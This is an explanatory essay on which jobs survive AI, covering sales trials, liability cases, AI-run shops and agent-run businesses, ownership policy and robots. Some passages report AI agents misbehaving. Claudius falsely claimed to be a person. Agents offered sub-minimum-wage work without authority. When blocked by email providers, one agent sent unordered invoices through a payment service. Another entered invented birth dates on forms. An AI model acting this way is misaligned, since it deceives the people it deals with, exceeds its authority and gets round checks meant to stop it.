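*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the closest test of AI against working sales staff. It compared an AI sales agent called Javo with the live-chat staff of 20 furniture, beauty, hotel and holiday-rental websites from May to September 2026. Javo disclosed in its greeting that it was an AI. Of the visitors who started a chat with Javo, 11.26% bought or booked something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with Javo and 4.43 with a person. A conversation cost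 $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

The results call for caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, recruited many of the sites through its business contacts, and reports no independent review of the statistics. Visitors saw different chat windows, so the people who chose to talk to Javo may have differed from those who chose to talk to staff. The 59 staff were also ordinary employees, not the best salespeople a firm could hire.

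The cost difference is so large that a modest human advantage wouldn't save many of these jobs. Javo's true conversion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% below the staff's to 6% above it. At the low end of that range, people would make 11.2 sales in 100 conversations and Javo would make 10.6, but the people would cost $334 more. Each extra sale would cost the firm about $600. A firm might pay that to sell a sofa with a large profit margin, but not to sell shampoo.

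Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 had the same tools and extra instructions from a sales trainer. Javo probably did better because its developers had trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, so its results don't mean that any chatbot can sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues similarly that writing persuasive text is not the same as reliably running a sales process that suits the buyer. Training seems to close much of this gap, so the gap protects salespeople only temporarily, and newer general-purpose models may need less training of this kind.

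### How persuasive is AI compared with good salespeople?

Evidence on experienced salespeople comes mostly from simulations. SalesLLM, a benchmark that Tannenbaum used, has AI models sell to a simulated customer whose attitude ranges from cooperative to hostile. In its original Chinese tests, the best of 15 models matched junior-to-intermediate salespeople but not experts.

Tannenbaum then paid 24 people with sales experience to try the English version. On a ten-point scale, sellers with one to three years of experience scored 6.13 and those with at least five years scored 6.88. The best general-purpose model scored 6.21. Javo scored 7.01, but its lead over the experienced sellers is within the margin of error. The artificial customers are also unreliable. When researchers swapped one for another, the models' two sets of scores on the English version had a correlation of only 0.24.

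Persuading someone to choose a product also doesn't guarantee a lasting sale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people selected a book under one of five conditions. Between 30% and 39% of the people in each condition kept their book, and the differences between conditions could have been due to chance.

### AI finds the customer and a person closes

AI can also take over part of a sale and leave the rest to a person. *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment at a company that sold credit cards by telephone. Human agents had spent most of their time trying to reach people and dealing with those who hung up. In the experiment, an AI system made the first call, asked whether the customer was interested, and passed only the serious prospects to human agents.

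The Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) summarises results for 40 sales agents and 3,144 prospective customers. Agents with AI support successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions outside the chatbot's training as agents without it, and nearly doubled credit-card sales. The most skilled agents gained most. They enjoyed the harder conversations and wrote new sales scripts, while less skilled agents struggled with the constant difficult questions.

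AI had the opposite effect on skill differences in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant used during support conversations raised the number of problems novice agents solved per hour by 34% but hardly helped the best agents. A later version, with data on 5,172 agents, reports an average gain of 15% and small declines in quality among the most experienced agents.

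The difference probably comes from how the firms used AI. The support assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to beginners, while the telephone system removed the easy part of the job and left beginners with the hard part. Neither study measured how many people the firm needed afterwards. If sales per prospect double and AI makes all the first calls, a firm needs fewer agents to sell the same number of cards.

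Companies that sell to other businesses have started to divide the work in the same way. They often employ sales development representatives, who answer enquiries and decide which ones are worth a senior salesperson's time. Tunguz (2025) reports in *Vercel's AI Sales Agent* that the software company Vercel reduced the number of these representatives from ten to one over six weeks, with no change in conversion rates.

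The payments company PayPal used AI to handle 8,000 prospects a month whom nobody was going to call. SaaStr reports that about 50% more of them agreed to a meeting than when people worked alone, though this figure comes from a conference talk that PayPal gave with the software's vendor. The PayPal case is better for salespeople than Vercel's, because more meetings mean more work for the people who close sales. But sales development is often a first job in business sales, and Clara Shih expects AI to manage many of the people who still do it. If firms cut these jobs, they could run short of experienced salespeople, as they could with engineers.

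### Are people getting used to AI?

Some people prefer to talk to AI when it is convenient. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters made all hiring decisions.

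Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Jabarian and Henkel found in the 2026 version of their study that the people hired this way were no less productive. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, perhaps because scheduling was easier. But applicants rated the AI's conversation as less natural, and about 7% of its interviews had technical problems.

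The interview results may not apply to sales calls, because job applicants want something from the company and so have more reason to stay on the line than someone who gets an unexpected call about a credit card. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, also points out that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, and that some applicants refused to talk to the AI.

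Another experiment tested whether people prefer to buy human work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had participants design computer games with an AI coding agent and sell them to other participants. Across three studies with 1,025 people, games the AI designed alone did better than those by amateurs and professional creatives. Telling buyers that a person had designed a game didn't make them willing to pay more. This result counts against a general preference for human involvement, though buyers might still value a human seller more than a human designer.

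The 2019 and 2026 trials differ in too many respects to establish that aversion to AI sellers has faded. Disclosure cut sales by four-fifths in 2019, while Javo matched people despite disclosure in 2026. But the 2019 chatbot phoned people who hadn't asked for a call, whereas the 2026 shoppers started a typed conversation themselves. AI had also become far better in between. Luo and colleagues' finding that the penalty was smaller among customers with experience of AI is consistent with fading aversion. A convincing test would repeat the 2019 calls with a modern AI system that discloses what it is.

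Even an aversion to machines as strong as the one in 2019 might not protect telephone sales jobs. A machine that sells a fifth as often as a person is still cheaper per sale if each call costs less than a fifth as much. Javo's conversations cost 1.8% as much as human ones, although voice calls are probably more expensive than chat. Salespeople are protected mainly when prospects are scarce. A firm with only 1,000 possible customers would lose most of its sales by using a machine they dislike, but one with millions of names could make more calls.

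### When the buyer is also an AI

All of these trials had human buyers. Some people now let AI agents compare products, pay and arrange delivery for them, which removes the person from the buying side too. In May 2026, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare called sellers safe because humans control budgets, but a month later he warned about AI agents that buy for people. *AI Agents vs Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that he considers it "incredibly hard" for a small business to convince an agent to buy from it, because personal relationships and local reputation no longer count.

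Prince's warning doesn't rest on independent research, and Cloudflare sells technology that small businesses might need in response. But his reasoning is sound, though limited. Each part of the relationship argument gets weaker when an agent makes the choice instead of a person. An agent can compare specifications, prices and reviews without trusting anyone's word. It can also check the terms of a guarantee, and the time a salesperson spent on a visit need not affect its choice.

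How much this matters depends on what people are willing to delegate. A hospital might let an AI agent reorder gloves from the cheapest supplier, but several people would probably want to discuss a new analyser, and one of them would have to sign the contract. Salespeople could then stop handling repeat orders but still negotiate the terms of those orders. Chatbots already provide some of the advice that shop assistants give, which helps explain why the Copilot study ranked sales among the occupations where AI is most applicable.

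Business buyers still seem to want people involved in important decisions. According to Gartner research cited by AiSDR, 69% of buyers check what AI tells them with a salesperson. Gartner also predicts that by 2030, 75% will prefer sales experiences built around human contact. AiSDR sells AI that does the early stages of selling, so it benefits from the idea that people should do the later ones. Buyers may also say in a survey that they prefer people, but choose an AI agent when it offers them a lower price.

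### Which sales jobs are safest?

The argument that salespeople will remain is strongest for those who sell expensive, complicated products to other organisations. If a contract brings in $200,000 of profit, a representative who raises the chance of winning it by one percentage point adds $2,000 in expected profit, far more than using AI for a few conversations would save. Prospects are also scarce, and buyers are likely to want a person who can answer for problems later. But this argument is based on reasoning and surveys, since none of these trials compared AI with account managers on large contracts.

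About 303,200 Americans sell technical and scientific products, or fewer than one worker in 500. Wagedex's *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Technical and Scientific Products Job Outlook* gives the newest official projection, only about 350 more such jobs a year. Another 1.3 million represent makers and wholesalers of non-technical products. Representatives who travel to see long-standing customers are probably safer than those who phone strangers from an office, but the official figures don't count the two groups separately.

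Shop assistants are by far the largest group, at almost 4.3 million. They have some protection from automation, mainly because someone has to restock the shelves, find the right size and watch for thieves, and because many customers still like to see products before buying them. Relationships with customers protect them less. The main threat to these jobs is online shopping, which could grow faster if AI gives shoppers better advice than a website's search box does. Shop assistants' pay is about 30% below the median for all US workers, so many of these jobs could remain without being well paid.

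Shop assistants and sales representatives hold only about 3.5% of US jobs. Including insurance agents, estate agents and others who sell for a living would raise the share, but even if all of them kept their jobs, they would be a small minority of today's workers.

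## Will owners remain, and could most people become one?

Shareholders will remain as long as the law protects their property, but holding shares isn't work in the way that running a business is. AI is still bad at running businesses. In a test in late 2026, AI agents started 15 businesses, and every one lost money. Most people could register a business, but few own enough capital to live on.

The word "owner" covers holding capital, running a business, and being accountable for the result, which often go together. Only running a business is an occupation. The three are separated at Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," and it does much of the work of running the shop, such as ordering stock and setting prices. But Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, provided the capital, and its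 founders signed the lease. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff, according to Fortune (2026), so a clerk with a claim for unpaid wages would bring it against the company.

### Who answers for an AI's mistakes?

No major legal system treats AI as a person that can own property, owe money or stand trial. Anyone harmed by an AI system therefore has to bring a claim against a person or company, usually the one that made or used the system.

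Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt to book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said that passengers couldn't apply after travelling, and the airline refused the refund. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

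The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow it. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about liability for pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today cites it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. The same reasoning probably applies to newer agents that spend money and make agreements, because a firm chooses to give them those powers.

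Companies that supply AI may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to other companies. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, an injured person will be able to sue the software's supplier as well as the employer, but still not the software itself.

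Liability of this kind does little to preserve jobs. Air Canada had to pay for the mistake afterwards, but it didn't have to employ anyone to check the chatbot's answers first. If a firm's chatbot makes a mistake that costs it C$812 once in 10,000 conversations, that adds about eight cents to the cost of each conversation. In the trial of the sales agent Javo, replacing human chat staff saved more than three dollars a conversation. A firm with those costs would automate the work and pay the occasional claim, though it might decide differently if one mistake could kill somebody.

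### How many people does accountability need?

Company law requires only a few human directors. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one to be. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which they still owe if they give the work to a machine. But a small company needs only one director, who can also be a director of other companies, and this requirement doesn't depend on how many people the company employs.

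Rules that require a licensed professional to approve each piece of work protect more jobs, though how many depends on what the approval involves. An engineer who spends 1,600 hours a year checking AI-generated designs, at 20 hours each, can approve 80 of them. If the engineer only glances at each design for six minutes, the number rises to 16,000. The signature looks the same either way, but approving the same number of designs takes 200 times as many engineers when each check lasts 20 hours.

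Regulators can require careful supervision. American engineering boards discipline engineers who stamp plans they didn't supervise, and many states limit how many technicians one pharmacist may oversee. A legislature could set a similar limit on how many AI systems one person may supervise. This would protect jobs but also make designs and prescriptions more expensive, so customers and employers would have a reason to oppose it once AI had a good safety record.

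The person who signs may also have no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after sensors iced over, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take control.

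A clearer example for employment is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a television programme on a phone, so the blame was partly deserved. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, which people are bad at.

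Elish's argument leaves room for accountable people to remain, but it implies that some of their jobs could be bad, since a firm may prefer to have a junior supervisor take the blame. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury's forecast of "meat shields" applies the same idea to software. These people would be employees and might own nothing, so they don't match the owner in the three-role claim. Neither does the highly valued person Kai-Fu Lee expects companies to keep to direct AI and answer for it.

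Legislators could also make AI agents themselves accountable by giving them a legal status similar to that of companies, with compulsory insurance to pay their victims. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that flexible American rules on limited liability companies might already let software control a company with no human members, though the idea is largely untested. The main argument against giving AI agents legal status is that the people who profit from an AI system could leave their liabilities with an entity that has little money and can't go to prison.

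### A shop in an office

Running a business is the part of ownership that AI could take over without a change in the law. The best-known test is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office.

In the first phase, in early 2025, the shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shelves.

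Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For part of two days, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

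The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business now rarely lost money in a week, and it expanded to New York and London.

This phase also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius and approved its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so had many of the same weaknesses. A separate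 agent that made branded clothing was more useful, probably because its role was distinct.

Both agents also made legal mistakes. They were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, less than California's minimum wage. A person caught the mistake each time. If nobody had, the people and companies behind the shop would have faced the consequences.

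The results suggest that an AI manager benefits more from procedures and good information than from having an AI boss. But Claudius had unusually easy trading conditions, because its customers worked a short walk from the refrigerator and found the experiment entertaining. Their motives were also unusual, since many tried to trick it for fun.

### Shops with a front door

Andon Labs has since given the AI Luna $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease on a shop in a part of San Francisco with plenty of foot traffic. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter had to buy a root beer from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was at the counter. After five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

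The clerk, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it had mistaken for a coaster. But he also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

In August, the AI store manager Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the recommendation followed repeated warnings, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. The AI identified a problem and proposed a response, but its human employers made the decision that had legal consequences.

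A café in Stockholm started better. The AI agent Mona registered the business, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first two weeks. But almost a third of that could have come from two unusual deals, in which one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. Mona also made strange purchases, including 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

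By November the café's novelty had worn off. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing costs were at least as high as the café's revenue. Human owners also open cafés that fail, so one café and one gift shop are little evidence of how AI managers compare with people. The computing costs are a problem more specific to AI managers, though AI is getting cheaper quickly.

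In both businesses, the work AI took over was the owner-manager's, and the people who kept their jobs were clerks and baristas. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the three-role claim were true.

### Businesses with no employees

Some recent tests removed human workers as well. Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models a computer, a bank account with $300 and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, their only income was $5 that one model had paid itself. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports costs of about $2,800 for computing and $360 for purchases.

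The agents also treated strangers badly. They sent 2,797 emails, many to people who had posted on a public forum that they were looking for work. When email providers blocked an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8, it sent 50 invoices for work nobody had ordered, because the payment company would email them for it. Together with a few from another agent, the invoices came to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. The experiment had almost no rules, so it is better evidence of what AI does under a crude instruction than of what it could earn in a well-run business.

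Andon Labs ran a stricter test in November and December, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). It had three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages, required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and allowed only products that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
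| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses match those on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* and exclude computing costs. Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and turned customers away. Fable sold funeral programmes and sold energy reports to builders, but it spent more on finding customers than they paid.

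Most human businesses would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence. Fable's sales rate is more informative. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with 4% for a typical human-run business. Its five businesses lost about $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711. With a 4% sales rate and the same spending, revenue would have been about $1,642, almost enough to break even before computing costs. AI may therefore be fairly close to running some small online businesses at a profit, as Andon Labs believes.

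AI does far better when it doesn't have to find customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It must find suppliers, bargain with dishonest ones and deal with late deliveries. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the best score has been rising by about $822 a month. But the simulation generates the buyers, based on factors such as price and weather. In the real tests, models had to work out what people would want to buy, then find those people. AI looks weakest at this work, which is a large part of what an entrepreneur does.

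Some small tasks also depended on being a legal person. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini twice entered an invented date of birth on a form, while Fable refused to. A company could have one human sign for hundreds of AI-run businesses, so these tasks hardly guarantee work for many owners.

Andon Labs now offers Pion to people on a waiting list. The platform is meant to run any company autonomously. If it works, someone could own a company's capital and be responsible for its results while doing almost none of the work. The number of owners could then grow even as fewer people ran businesses for a living.

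### Could everyone run a small business?

A very large number of people already own a business in the legal sense. The US Census Bureau counted 29.8 million businesses without employees in 2022, which took in about $1.7 trillion, or an average of $57,000 each, before expenses. Some are profitable consultancies and many are sideline jobs. The statistics also count an Uber driver as an owner, although Uber's software sets the fares and assigns the trips, which in practice puts the driver in Clara Shih's category of AI-managed workers.

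AI makes it easier to start a firm, because one person can use it to build a website, keep the accounts and write to customers. But everyone else can use it for the same things. Suppose a town's businesses spend $1 million a year on bookkeeping, and AI lets the number of bookkeeping firms rise from 10 to 100. If total spending stays the same, average revenue per firm falls from $100,000 to $10,000. More people can make a living this way only if customers spend more in total, or if the new firms sell things that nobody sold before. Pay can fall when technology makes a trade easier to enter, as happened in taxi driving.

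New businesses also often close early. In US government data on workplaces with employees, about a fifth of new ones close within a year and about half within five years. Someone who gives up a salary to start a business can usually look for another job if it fails. If automation had removed most jobs, they would have to start a second business, with less money and more competitors. Founders would need savings or public support, so widespread self-employment would depend on how many people have capital.

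### Who could live on capital?

A shareholder's income doesn't depend on doing any task well, so AI can't replace a shareholder the way it can replace a salaried worker. AI can even raise a shareholder's income. Suppose a firm has annual revenue of $10 million and pays $6 million in wages and $3 million in other costs, leaving a profit of $1 million. If AI costing $0.5 million a year replaces the workers who earn half of those wages, profit rises to $3.5 million.

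The owners keep that gain only if something stops competitors from making the same change and cutting their prices. This could be a patent, a good location, a trusted brand or access to scarce computing power. Without such an advantage, most of the gain goes to customers. Although owners as a group are well placed, AI can ruin individual owners, such as someone whose translation agency sells what a chatbot now provides almost free.

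Shares are also very unevenly spread. The Federal Reserve estimated in 2025 that the richest tenth of American households held close to nine-tenths of all shares, and the poorer half about 1%. Most families are owners in the weakest sense, since 58% had some shares in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, mostly through retirement accounts. The median holding among those families was about $52,000.

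Someone who wants savings to last might spend 4% of them a year. At that rate, the median shareholding family's $52,000 in shares would provide about $2,100 a year. An income of $50,000, roughly what a typical American worker earns, would require $1.25 million. Even if AI made every share ten times as valuable, that family would get less than $21,000 a year, and the 42% of families without shares would get nothing. Cheaper goods would let such an income buy more, though they would help least with housing where land is scarce.

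People can become owners by saving, but they mostly save out of wages. If wages fell towards zero, as they do in some economic models of full automation, anyone who hadn't bought assets by then would have nothing to buy them with.

### Ways to spread ownership

Governments could give people capital directly. A US law passed in 2025 puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The main objection is that the amount is tiny. If it grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, which would provide an income of less than $100 a year. Families can add their own money, so the accounts may help children of richer parents most.

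A public fund could hold the assets instead. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every eligible resident an annual dividend, which has been between about $1,000 and $2,000 in most recent years. A national fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying 340 million Americans $10,000 each would cost $3.4 trillion a year. A fund paying out 4% a year would need $85 trillion to cover that, well over twice the annual output of the US economy. Politicians can also spend the money on something else. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to help with a budget deficit.

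Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a way to build such a fund in 2021. Large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and the fund would distribute the proceeds to all adults. Because the fund would own part of every large company, nobody would need to guess which ones AI would make rich. However, existing shareholders' stakes would shrink every year, and companies could try to avoid the tax by moving abroad or by staying private, which would make their value harder to measure.

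Other proposals would tax the use of AI or robots and pay out the revenue in cash. Deciding which uses to tax is difficult. A charge on each use of a model would fall equally on a firm that replaces its accountants and on a nurse who dictates notes, and firms could avoid it by buying the same service from another country. A tax on profits avoids the need to decide which uses to tax because it doesn't depend on how a firm made its money. But cash payments don't give people assets of their own, so a later government could stop the income.

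Employee ownership requires no new tax. A firm gives its workers shares, and if AI makes the firm more profitable, the workers gain as owners what they may lose in wages. But a worker's job and savings then depend on the same company, and someone who loses the job early may own few shares. Employee ownership also wouldn't help people who never get hired, who could be the largest group in need if firms keep cutting entry-level jobs.

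## What work does the list leave out?

The list leaves out about three-fifths of employed Americans, even if it is read generously to include managers and the self-employed. About half of American workers do hands-on or face-to-face jobs that aren't on the list, such as nursing, teaching, driving, building and cooking. Capable robots would put much of the physical work at risk, but very few are doing useful work yet.

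### Counting the three roles

American job statistics have no category for owners, so the closest substitutes are managers and the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which is based on a survey of employers, reports 155.5 million jobs in May 2025. Of these, 11.1 million were in management, 5.3 million in computing, 2.6 million in architecture and engineering, and 13.4 million in sales. Together, these groups made up 20.9% of the total.

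These groups are much broader than the three roles. They include 3.1 million cashiers, about 717,000 help-desk staff, and managers who own no part of the firm they work for. Engineers and people who build or test software hold only about 4 million jobs, or 2.5%.

The employer survey leaves out people who work for themselves and haven't set up a company. A household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*, includes them. In the third quarter of 2026, it counted 28% of workers (46.1 million of 163 million) in the same four groups. It has almost twice as many managers as the employer survey, partly because it counts self-employed farmers as managers. People may also be more likely than their employers to describe their jobs as management.

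Some owners work in other occupations, such as self-employed plumbers. In the household survey, 9.7 million people are self-employed without a company. Another 7 million work for a company they own, according to FRED's *Employment Level* (2026). Many of these people are already in the four groups. A self-employed estate agent, for example, counts as a sales worker. Even if none of them were, the total would be 62.8 million, or 39% of workers. The three roles therefore cover between 28% and 39% of workers, and at least 100 million people do something else.

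| Occupational group, third quarter of 2026 | Workers (millions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management, computing, engineering and sales | 46.1 | 28% |
| Health care | 16.5 | 10% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.2 | 10% |
| Driving and moving goods | 12.2 | 7% |
| Business and finance | 10.1 | 6% |
| Teaching and libraries | 9.0 | 6% |
| Preparing and serving food | 8.1 | 5% |
| Construction and mining | 8.1 | 5% |
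| Factory production | 7.9 | 5% |
| Cleaning and groundskeeping | 5.8 | 4% |
| Installation and repair | 4.9 | 3% |
| Personal care and services | 3.9 | 2% |
| Police, fire and security | 3.2 | 2% |
| Science, social services, law, arts and farming | 11.0 | 7% |

Several occupations outside the list pay more than the national average of $69,770 a year. Registered nurses average $101,420, primary school teachers $72,650 and electricians $71,490. Sales workers, who are on the list, average $54,960. The largest American occupation, home health and personal care aides, is also outside the list, but it is badly paid. Its 4.3 million workers earn an average of $36,120.

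Some of this work is also growing. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) cites an official projection of 847,300 more home health and personal care aides by 2035, about one in seven of the jobs the economy is expected to add. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the growth in health care to an ageing population and more chronic disease. A job that AI can't do may still disappear for other reasons. In the household survey, employment in construction and mining fell 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although changes in the survey's population estimates may explain part of the fall.

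### How close are robots to doing physical work?

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat a few movements in a space engineers have arranged for them. Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people, so they could in principle take over jobs that factory robots can't do.

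Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports estimates by the research firm IDC. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, similarly put the number of humanoids actually working in the low thousands.

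The robots in use do narrow tasks. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, which is a small volume for a large distribution centre. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) puts Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362, though Agility has a $300 million order for delivery in 2027.

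The price of a humanoid robot is no longer the main obstacle to using one, because getting it to do a useful job costs far more. Humanoids sold for an average of about $29,600 in early 2026, less than a home aide earns in a year. The robot maker Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial, roughly what seven average American workers earn in a year.

A robot's error rate also affects which jobs it can do. Agility reports that its robot Digit moved about 25,000 crates for the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, which suggests about 500 failures. That rate is workable in a warehouse, because if a robot moves 60 crates an hour and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, one person can look after ten robots. But a care home could not use a robot that dropped a patient once in every 50 lifts.

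Automation is much further along in driving. Waymo now offers driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. In September, Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a human driver gives 20 rides a day, that is the work of about 2,500 drivers.

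Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which wears out the cars and adds to traffic. This probably won't save many drivers' jobs, because an empty taxi costs less to run when there is no driver to pay. Taxi driving is also easier to automate than many other driving jobs, because a delivery driver has to carry the parcel to the door.

### Are the trades only a matter of time?

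Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop modern AI, expects AI to automate physical work as well as office work. In an interview covered by Royle (2025), in *The scientist that helped create AI*, he said that jobs done at a keyboard would be automated first. Trades such as plumbing would take longer, but he considers their safety "only a temporary thing" because he expects companies to collect more data as they deploy more robots, and to use it to improve the robots.

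The shipment figures give this argument some support, since many of today's humanoids are used mainly to produce data. Robots also have an advantage over apprentices, because once one robot learns to solder a pipe, its maker can copy the skill to all the others. But a robot learns little from moving crates about how to find a leak behind a bathroom wall. Plumbers work in homes that differ from one another, and a company can't easily collect data there until its robots are good enough for people to let them in.

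Bengio gives no date for the trades, and a date would be hard to choose because it depends on how fast robot shipments grow. IDC expects annual shipments of humanoids to exceed 750,000 by 2030. Suppose every robot went to the United States and replaced one of the 81 million people in hands-on and face-to-face jobs. At a constant 750,000 a year, replacing them all would take more than a century. But to reach 750,000 by 2030, shipments must nearly double every year from now, and if they kept doubling after that, there would be enough robots by 2036.

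The second calculation assumes that robots will be able to do the work and that factories can keep doubling their output. Progress on both will probably be less smooth than that. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will be using humanoid robots in full production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. Tesla has begun to build its own humanoid, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, doesn't expect to start selling it to other companies until around the end of 2027. The trades are probably safe for several years, but someone who starts an apprenticeship at 18 today will want to work until about 2070.

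AI could also lower tradespeople's pay long before robots replace them. Electricians are paid partly for working out what is wrong. If an AI system can do that through a phone camera and then explain each step of the repair, more people will be able to do the job, much as satellite navigation let more people drive taxis. Licensing rules would slow this for electricians but not for handymen.

### What people accept from a machine

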